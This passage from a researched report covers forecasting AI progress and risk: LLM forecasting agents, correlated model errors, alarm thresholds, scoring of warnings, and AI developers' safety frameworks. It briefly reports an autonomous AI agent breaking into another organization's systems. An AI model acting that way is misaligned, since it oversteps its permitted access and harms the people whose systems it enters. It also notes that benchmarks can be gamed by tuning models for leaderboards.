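A second experiment shows this anchoring more clearly. Goel and colleagues gave every agent the weakest agent's opening forecasts. Three months later, every agent still had negative Brier skill, even though the simulation reported their poor scores as questions resolved. Agents that could have done much better by discarding the old forecasts only adjusted them.

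Agents did worse when the researchers stopped them from saving notes, so starting afresh every day isn't an easy remedy. Without notes, they sometimes moved too far toward an unsupported answer on weak evidence. When the researchers instead cut off the supply of new articles, GPT 5.5 kept revising its forecasts and became more confident without new evidence.

GPT 5.5 sometimes updated its forecasts earlier than Polymarket's traders and sometimes later. It moved before them on the Super Bowl and Portugal's presidential runoff. On who would become Nepal's prime minister, it moved in the same direction as the traders but slightly later, partly because its archive had no social media posts. These are only a few examples, and newer models may well do better. None of the results measure the speed of updates on AI questions, which were a tiny part of the set.

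### Many agents, few models

If agents are cheap to run, a platform could average the forecasts of hundreds of them, as it does with people's. Averaging helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. It defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for Yes and 0 for No) and found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors.

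With equally accurate forecasters whose errors all have a correlation of r, the average of k of them is as accurate as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones.

| Forecasters averaged | Independent equivalent if r = 0.2 | Independent equivalent if r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

The paper gives about 1.3 as the value for three models, but this is the limit for any number of models. A correlation of 0.2 falls within the 0.1 to 0.3 range that Spiro quotes for people.

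That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. If two forecasters say 50% for every toss in a series of coin tosses, their errors have a correlation of 1, because both errors depend only on how the coin lands. Any two sensible forecasters will share some error this way on yes/no questions. A better measure would be whether the models depart from the crowd forecast in the same direction.

The models are also older, and they answered with a single number without searching for news or explaining their reasoning. Their Brier scores were 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.084 for the Metaculus crowd. Some had probably seen the answers in training, but leaving out the 27% of questions where this seemed likely barely changed the correlation.

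Spiro also checked whether forecasters had begun to copy the models. The study took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and compared the crowd forecast just before that month with the one after 1 February 2023. The crowd had tended to move toward the models' view (a correlation of 0.20), but both the crowd and the models had also moved toward the eventual outcome. In a regression that controlled for this, the crowd moved an extra 0.23 points toward the models for every 10 points between them, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.36).

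The test had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so a small influence could easily have gone undetected. The date is a more serious limit, because by February 2023 ChatGPT had been available to forecasters for about two months and none of the three models in the study existed yet. The result is therefore almost no evidence of how far people copy AI forecasts now.

The bot tournaments provide more recent evidence on combining agents. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten. Wilson reports that in the summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.1, compared with −0.26 for the best ten. This is partly because the extra bots were less skilled, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared errors, but it does show that adding more agents doesn't make up for lower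 skill.

Agents' forecasts can also become more alike when the agents see one another's forecasts. Goel and colleagues ran three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 together and showed each the average forecast. Their forecasts converged, whereas those of copies running separately drifted apart. The researchers had told the agents that they would be scored relative to their peers, expecting this to encourage distinct forecasts. But such scoring also makes it safe to copy the average, as it does on Metaculus.

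When agents built on the same model update quickly, their shared view can look like a consensus. Suppose a platform weighted agents the way Metaculus weights people, with the newest entries counting most. If 100 forecasters have entered a question and 13 of them, all agents built on one model, update within minutes of an announcement, those 13 hold about 53% of the weight, enough to set the crowd forecast by themselves until others respond. Counting all the agents built on one model as a single forecaster would prevent this, though agents built on different models may still rely on the same news service. The 12 best of Metaculus's own bots all used AskNews.

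Giving AI agents different sources of evidence would make them more useful than adding more copies would. Agents that read only public news can spread a signal about AI capabilities faster once someone publishes it, but they cannot supply what an engineer has seen inside a company.

AI forecasters may also share people's blind spots. Spiro found that the models' average errors in five subjects had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the Metaculus crowd before ChatGPT, and suggests that the models learned them from human writing. Five subjects is weak evidence, but Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one within months.

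## Turning forecasts into warnings about AI

A 5% forecast, such as the one for a Millennium Prize problem, can be reason enough to prepare even though the event is unlikely, depending on what the preparation costs and how much loss it would prevent.

### When a probability becomes an alarm

Suppose a hospital group can spend $1 million on protecting its computers against attacks by AI agents. If an attack comes, the protection will save it $20 million. Without protection, its expected loss is $20 million times the probability of an attack, so it should pay whenever that probability is above

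Alarm threshold = cost of acting / loss avoided = 1/20 = 5%

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, uses this cost-loss ratio to work out what a forecast is worth to different users, and credits it to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, write it in terms of mistakes:

Alarm threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

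A false alarm costs the hospitals $1 million. A miss costs them $19 million, which is the $20 million loss minus the $1 million they didn't spend. The threshold is again 5%.

Taggart and Wilke, who work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, give the example of an imaginary town on a river. If a flood would cover a causeway, a miss is about as bad as a false alarm, so the town should warn people when the chance of that reaches 50%. If the flood would close the school, a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold falls to 25%. If it would cut off a third of the town, a miss is four times as bad, and the threshold is 20%.

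Most alarms at a low threshold will be false, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. At 5%, 19 alarms in 20 are false. The hospitals still break even, because 20 alarms cost $20 million and the one real attack would have cost the same. An official who acts on such odds should publish the threshold beforehand, since the 19 false alarms will otherwise look like incompetence.

For AI, the hardest number to estimate is the loss that acting would avoid. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the US research organization RAND, that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would change that probability. If the hospitals' protection stops only half the damage, their threshold for acting doubles to 10%.

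A very large possible loss causes a different problem. If a $1 billion measure could prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe, the threshold for acting is a 0.01% probability, a tenth of the lowest that Metaculus accepts. Even the lowest possible forecast there would favor acting. Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of precaution, and that premature rules have drawbacks, such as favoring large companies and hampering defensive uses of AI. They recommend starting with investments that are useful no matter when advanced AI arrives, such as expertise in testing models.

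*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes testing which emergency capabilities would remain effective across many possible futures, rather than planning only for the most likely one. One reason is that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. But planners still have to decide how much to spend on each capability, which depends partly on how likely they think they are to need it.

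Officials can also set several thresholds. In Taggart and Wilke's framework, the warning level can depend on lead time as well as probability. They applied it to Cyclone Jasper, which hit Queensland in December 2023. Two days ahead, their rules allowed only the lowest level of warning, whatever the forecast, and higher levels became available the day before. For AI, officials could also set several probability thresholds, asking agencies to draft a plan at 2%, buy equipment at 10% and restrict a model's release at 40%.

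### Hits, false alarms and lead time

An alarm is a hit if it comes before the event by more than the time needed to prepare. An event without an alarm is a miss, and an alarm without an event is a false alarm.

A forecaster with a good average score may still warn too late. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and asks whether a new AI model will pass a hacking test on the last day. A forecast of 20% or more triggers an alarm, and preparing takes 60 days. Dana enters 25% and never changes it. Omar enters 19%, then switches to 99% on day 76. The model passes. Omar gets the better average Brier score, but only Dana's forecast triggers the alarm early enough to prepare.

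| | Dana | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score (0 to 1, lower is better) | 0.563 | 0.492 |
| Day the forecast crosses 20% | 1 | 76 |
| Lead time | 99 days | 24 days |
| Enough time to prepare? | Yes | No |

Omar has the better score, but only Dana's forecast was useful. But Dana might enter 25% on every question and raise dozens of false alarms, so a fair comparison also has to include events that never happened.

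*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) applies this standard to abilities that models gain suddenly during training. It caps the rate of false alarms, then compares methods by their lead time. To measure false alarms properly, the researchers needed training runs in which the ability would certainly never appear, so they created some by removing the necessary data or changing the model's design. The paper does not regard warning signs as forecasts unless they have been tested this way.

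With real events, it is often unclear whether an alarm was false or just early. If a platform warns that a capability will arrive by December and it arrives in February, a strict count records a false alarm, although the warning was useful. *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (2026) recommends separating slightly mistimed alerts from those unrelated to any event. It also recommends counting the days spent on alert and the number of separate alerts.

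The measured accuracy of forecasts also depends on which questions are counted. Suppose forecasters correctly give 50% to each of 100 developments that may happen at any time in the next five years. After one year, about 13 will have happened, and only those questions will have resolved. Anyone who checks the resolved questions then will find that events given a 50% chance happened every time. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) describes this effect and recommends counting only questions whose scheduled end has passed, even if that means discarding data or waiting.

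Todd's comparison of recent AI forecasts is partly open to the same objection. It included predictions for the end of 2026 before the year was over, when a benchmark forecast could already be shown to be too low but not yet too high.

*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) explains, citing an earlier proof, that any weighting of forecasters' scores by outcome distorts which forecast scores best. For example, a forecaster judged only on crises that occurred would do best by always predicting a crisis.

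Taggart and Wilke's score avoids this by penalizing both kinds of mistake. With a 20% threshold, the penalty is 0.8 for a miss, 0.2 for a false alarm, and zero otherwise. The Brier score is twice the average of this score over all thresholds. The Brier score therefore suits a platform whose readers have many thresholds, but it also rewards changes, such as a move from 60% to 70%, that may not affect anyone's decision.

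To test their score, Taggart and Wilke simulated a million days of heat warnings by fictitious forecasters.

| Forecaster | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Good information, correct thresholds | 0.0333 |
| Same information, warns too readily | 0.0350 |
| Same information, warns too reluctantly | 0.0352 |
| Poorer information, correct thresholds | 0.0984 |
| Never warns | 0.2267 |

In the simulation, thresholds that were 5 to 10 points off made the score about 5% worse, while poorer information almost tripled it. This is mildly reassuring for AI, where thresholds are partly guesswork. But people who disagree about the size of an AI catastrophe can have thresholds that differ by a factor of a hundred, and the simulation did not cover differences that large.

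### How quickly a crowd crosses the threshold

When a platform combines forecasts from people who update at different times, an alarm can come weeks late. Suppose 100 forecasters all forecast 10% when new evidence justifies 50%. Each week, a tenth of those who have not yet updated do so.

| Week | Forecasters who have updated | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14% | 10% |
| 2 | 19 | 18% | 10% |
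| 3 | 27 | 21% | 10% |
| 5 | 41 | 26% | 10% |
| 7 | 52 | 31% | 50% |

If the alarm threshold is 20%, the average crosses it in week 3 and the median in week 7. The median does not change for six weeks, even after almost half the forecasters have changed their forecasts.

The average can also be slower than the median. With a threshold of 40%, the average would not cross until week 14, because three quarters of the forecasters would have to update first, while the median would still cross in week 7. The average gives earlier warning when the threshold is closer to the old forecast than to the new one, which is likely when officials want to act on small probabilities.

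A drawback of using the average is that a few people can set off the alarm. On a question with 14 forecasters, two people who enter 99% would raise the average from 10% to 23% and leave the median unchanged. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which uses forecasting-tournament data, found that the median was generally more accurate than the average, which is consistent with the median being less sensitive to outliers.

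Giving more weight to recent forecasts makes the median respond faster. With Metaculus's weights, the crowd forecast would jump to 50% in week 2. In their contest system, Benjamin and colleagues used only the newest 40% of forecasts and gave the older of these less weight. Even without reducing those weights, their method's forecast would cross the threshold in week 3, after 21 people had updated.

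Discarding older forecasts also leaves a smaller crowd. On a question with 15 forecasters, the newest 40% is six people. *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023) examines this trade-off between recency and crowd size using the same contest and a European survey of economists. False alarms also come faster, because 13 people who believe a fake benchmark result can move Metaculus's forecast as quickly as 13 who have read a real one.

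In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024) try to discount old forecasts only when something has changed. They assume a one-in-ten chance of a change between any two consecutive forecasts. They sort the forecasts into five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and estimate how likely it is that the forecasts before and after each past moment come from different distributions. Each forecast's weight is the probability that it came after the latest change, and the crowd forecast is the weighted median.

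When opinion is stable, older forecasts lose weight gradually. After a clear shift, the earlier ones count for almost nothing. The researchers compared the method with three others on 650 Metaculus questions, checking each at an early, a middle and a late stage:

| Method (all medians) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every forecast counts equally | 0.143 |
| Newest 20% of forecasts | 0.143 |
| Steadily declining weights | 0.151 |
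| Kairosis | 0.137 |

Kairosis was the only method to beat the equal-weight median on all the researchers' measures, including those that gave early forecasts more weight. The two simple ways of favoring recent forecasts performed the same as or worse than ignoring dates. But the data did not identify forecasters, so the equal-weight median included forecasts that people had since replaced. The study therefore can't show how much kairosis would improve on a median of only current forecasts.

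The method also can't distinguish a well-informed shift in forecasts from a mistaken one. On four of the eight questions that Hassoun and colleagues show in detail, kairosis closely followed a crowd that turned out to be wrong, in some cases because an uncertain crowd had made exaggerated moves. A system that used it to trigger alarms would need a separate check on why the forecasts had moved.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

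Suppose an AI model has a 60% chance of enabling a serious cyberattack if its developer releases it without extra safeguards, and a 5% chance with them. The government will require the safeguards if the crowd forecast exceeds 20%. The forecast reaches 60%, the government requires them, and no attack happens. Forecasters who said 60% get a Brier score of 0.36, while those who said 5% get 0.0025. The people who raised the alarm therefore rank lower, and a government that recruits the top-ranked forecasters will hire those who saw little danger.

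No forecast could have been accurate in this case, because any forecast above 20% makes the true probability 5% and any other forecast makes it 60%. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call this the prophet's dilemma. Their example is a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads officials to impose social distancing, which keeps cases down.

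If the response is less abrupt, an accurate forecast can exist but may not get the best score. Suppose the chance that the government acts equals the forecast, so a 30% forecast brings a 30% chance of safeguards. The probability of an attack is then

60% − 55% × forecast

A forecast of 39% is accurate, because it makes the probability 39%. But a forecaster who alone could set the forecast would get a slightly better expected Brier score by choosing 42%, which makes safeguards more likely and lowers the true probability to 37%. The event is then easier to predict because it is less likely.

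In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that when a forecast can affect the outcome, under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. In their simulations, it was often off by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) likewise shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events through their forecasts.

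On a platform with hundreds of forecasters, one person rarely has much influence. A more common problem is that all of them take the government's likely response into account. A crowd forecast of a 10% chance of harm could then mean that a model is fairly safe, or that it is dangerous and forecasters expect officials to step in. Officials who take the forecast to mean the model is safe won't step in, even if it is dangerous.

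Conditional questions avoid the ambiguity. Forecasters would give one probability for the case where the government requires safeguards (5%) and another for the case where it doesn't (60%). Officials can use the difference to estimate how much risk the safeguards would remove, which they need for the alarm threshold. Boeken and colleagues prove that an accurate forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the condition covers every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. If the forecast also leads banks to strengthen their own security, a condition about government action alone does not provide that guarantee.

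Conditional questions are harder to score. If the government requires safeguards, nobody learns whether 60% was right. A forecaster who wants safeguards could enter 99% for the other case without risking any points. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail here, and offer two solutions:

- The organizer can tie forecasters' rewards to how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker, with a small ordinary score added to keep the probabilities accurate. This requires agreement on what counts as a good result.
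- The organizer can score an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true probability. A single yes/no outcome isn't enough to estimate this without bias, so the method needs several comparable cases. Routine break-ins at many companies might qualify, but a unique catastrophe would not.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes/no questions, a scoring rule can make the forecaster's best answer as close to accurate as one likes, provided the forecaster has limited influence on the outcome. They prove this is impossible with more than two outcomes, which excludes questions about the year an event will happen or the score a model will reach.

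Another option is to forecast only a short way ahead, which solves the problem but gives up most of the lead time. Boeken and colleagues mention researchers who limited their Covid-19 forecasts to a period too short for new restrictions to have much effect.

A warning is less likely to change the answer to a question about AI capabilities than to one about harm, since safeguards don't stop a model from passing a test. But Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, which may speed up AI. They compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which the chip industry adopted as a target.

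### Warning systems in use

AI companies can get the most direct warnings, because they can test models before release. Google DeepMind's safety framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without protective measures. The company also promises early warning evaluations with an alert threshold, which flags when a model may reach one of these levels before the next round of tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the company at 50% for monitoring risks and suggests that it also track signs other than capabilities.

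The right alert threshold depends on how fast AI is improving. In tests by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that has assessed more than 30 leading systems, models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a company that tested its models every six months would have to set the alert at about 60% of the dangerous level to be sure of catching a model before it reached that level.

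Anthropic's policy has moved away from fixed triggers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), the first version in 2023 set capability levels, listed the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't provide them in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version effective from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organized around risk reports, external review and a safety roadmap, and covers the old safety levels in an appendix. Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request external reviews of the risk reports.

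According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, one advantage of fixed "if-then commitments" is that they settle who will act and how without anyone having to predict when action will be needed. But the paper adds that companies' thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

Expert surveys cover longer periods, but their forecasts stay fixed between rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

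The order did not settle the question, because the models were already public. But two days before the order, anyone who wanted warning of government intervention in general had a forecast that implied only a 1% or 2% chance a month.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey with similar timing, which closed on 15 July, just before an autonomous OpenAI agent broke into another organization's systems.

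The Forecasting Research Institute's survey included conditional questions. The median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 would be $46 billion if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. These forecasts help officials decide how much to worry about fast progress, but not which policy would reduce the losses.

Alarms based on forecasts can also start and stop as the forecasts change. Kokotajlo's group published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, in April 2025. By late that year, Kokotajlo's estimate for advanced AI had moved from around 2027 to around 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that had argued for later dates, reports that Kokotajlo and a co-author then moved back toward their earlier view in the first quarter of 2026. A planner who followed these dates would have hurried, relaxed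 and hurried again within a year. Raising an alarm when the forecast probability reaches, for example, 20%, but ending it only when the probability falls below 10%, would prevent some of this.

Evidence of a slowdown can go out of date just as quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) describes a paper that argued the length of tasks AI can complete was about to level off. On the day that paper came out, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the upward trend.

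### Designs for a faster warning

The table compares five changes a forecasting platform could make. The timings refer to the earlier example with 100 forecasters.

| Design | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Blind first round, then disclosure | Independent judgments | A few days' delay for readers |
| New forecasts after major events | Median crosses the threshold in week 1 instead of week 7, if 60 people reply within days | More work, and someone has to choose the events |
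| Publishing the spread and the fastest movers | A visible sign in week 1 | False alarms when several people believe the same rumor |
| Short linked questions | Results within months, and an alarm as soon as an early sign appears | The link between questions is a matter of opinion |
| Rewards for first movers | A reason to report evidence early | Exaggeration, unless false alarms also carry a penalty |

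Collecting new forecasts after events would probably shorten the delay the most, because most of the delay in the example comes from people who haven't looked at the question again. Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on observable triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

The request could distort the answers, since forecasters may assume that the organizers think something important has happened. Sending the same request in a few randomly chosen quiet weeks would show how much forecasts move without important news.

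**Counting the fastest movers** uses information that the median leaves out. Suppose that in an ordinary week, each of the 100 forecasters has a 2% chance of making a large upward jump by mistake. If the platform raised an alert whenever seven or more people jumped in one week, false alerts would come about once every five years. In the example, where each person has a 10% chance of updating in the first week, the chance of an alert that week would be 88%. Lowering the threshold to five jumps would catch almost every real change but produce two or three false alerts a year.

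Those figures assume that people make mistakes independently. Seven people who read the same false report, or seven AI agents built on one model, could set off the alert together. The alert would be more reliable if the platform first held a **blind round**, in which it hid the crowd forecast again while people updated their own forecasts.

Small groups can use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which people make private estimates, discuss them, and then privately estimate again. Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, used the protocol with six professional forecasters and five policy experts to forecast whether the US government would lead a project to build advanced AI. Organizers could hold a workshop like this within days of a major announcement, but they couldn't run one for hundreds of questions.

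Short linked questions let officials decide in advance what an early sign will mean. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of passing a certain hacking test this quarter. Forecasters put the risk of a serious attack in the following year at 15% if it passes and 2% if it doesn't. The overall risk is 5.9%, below an alarm threshold of 10%. If the model passes, the risk rises to 15%, so officials can act that day without waiting for forecasters to update.

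A warning based on a test score is only as reliable as the test. Sarma and colleagues describe how benchmarks lose their value when models train on the questions or companies optimize for high scores. They mention that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public leaderboard. A company that wanted to avoid an alarm could hold back its best model.

Rewards for first movers need the most care. Market scoring rules already reward whoever moves the forecast first, and they penalize that person if the move was wrong. A simple bonus for early alarms would add no such penalty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 5% chance, and the platform offers a bonus of half a Brier point, paid only if the event happens, to anyone whose forecast reached 20% at least a month beforehand. Entering 20% instead of 5% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0225, but the expected bonus is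 0.025, so the forecaster gains by raising an alarm they don't believe in.

Taggart and Wilke's score removes that incentive. With a threshold of 20%, this forecaster can expect a penalty of 0.19 for raising the alarm and 0.04 for staying below the threshold. A platform could also reward lead time by applying the score every day, but only until a fixed deadline for preparing. Each day that a forecaster failed to raise a justified alarm would then add to the penalty.
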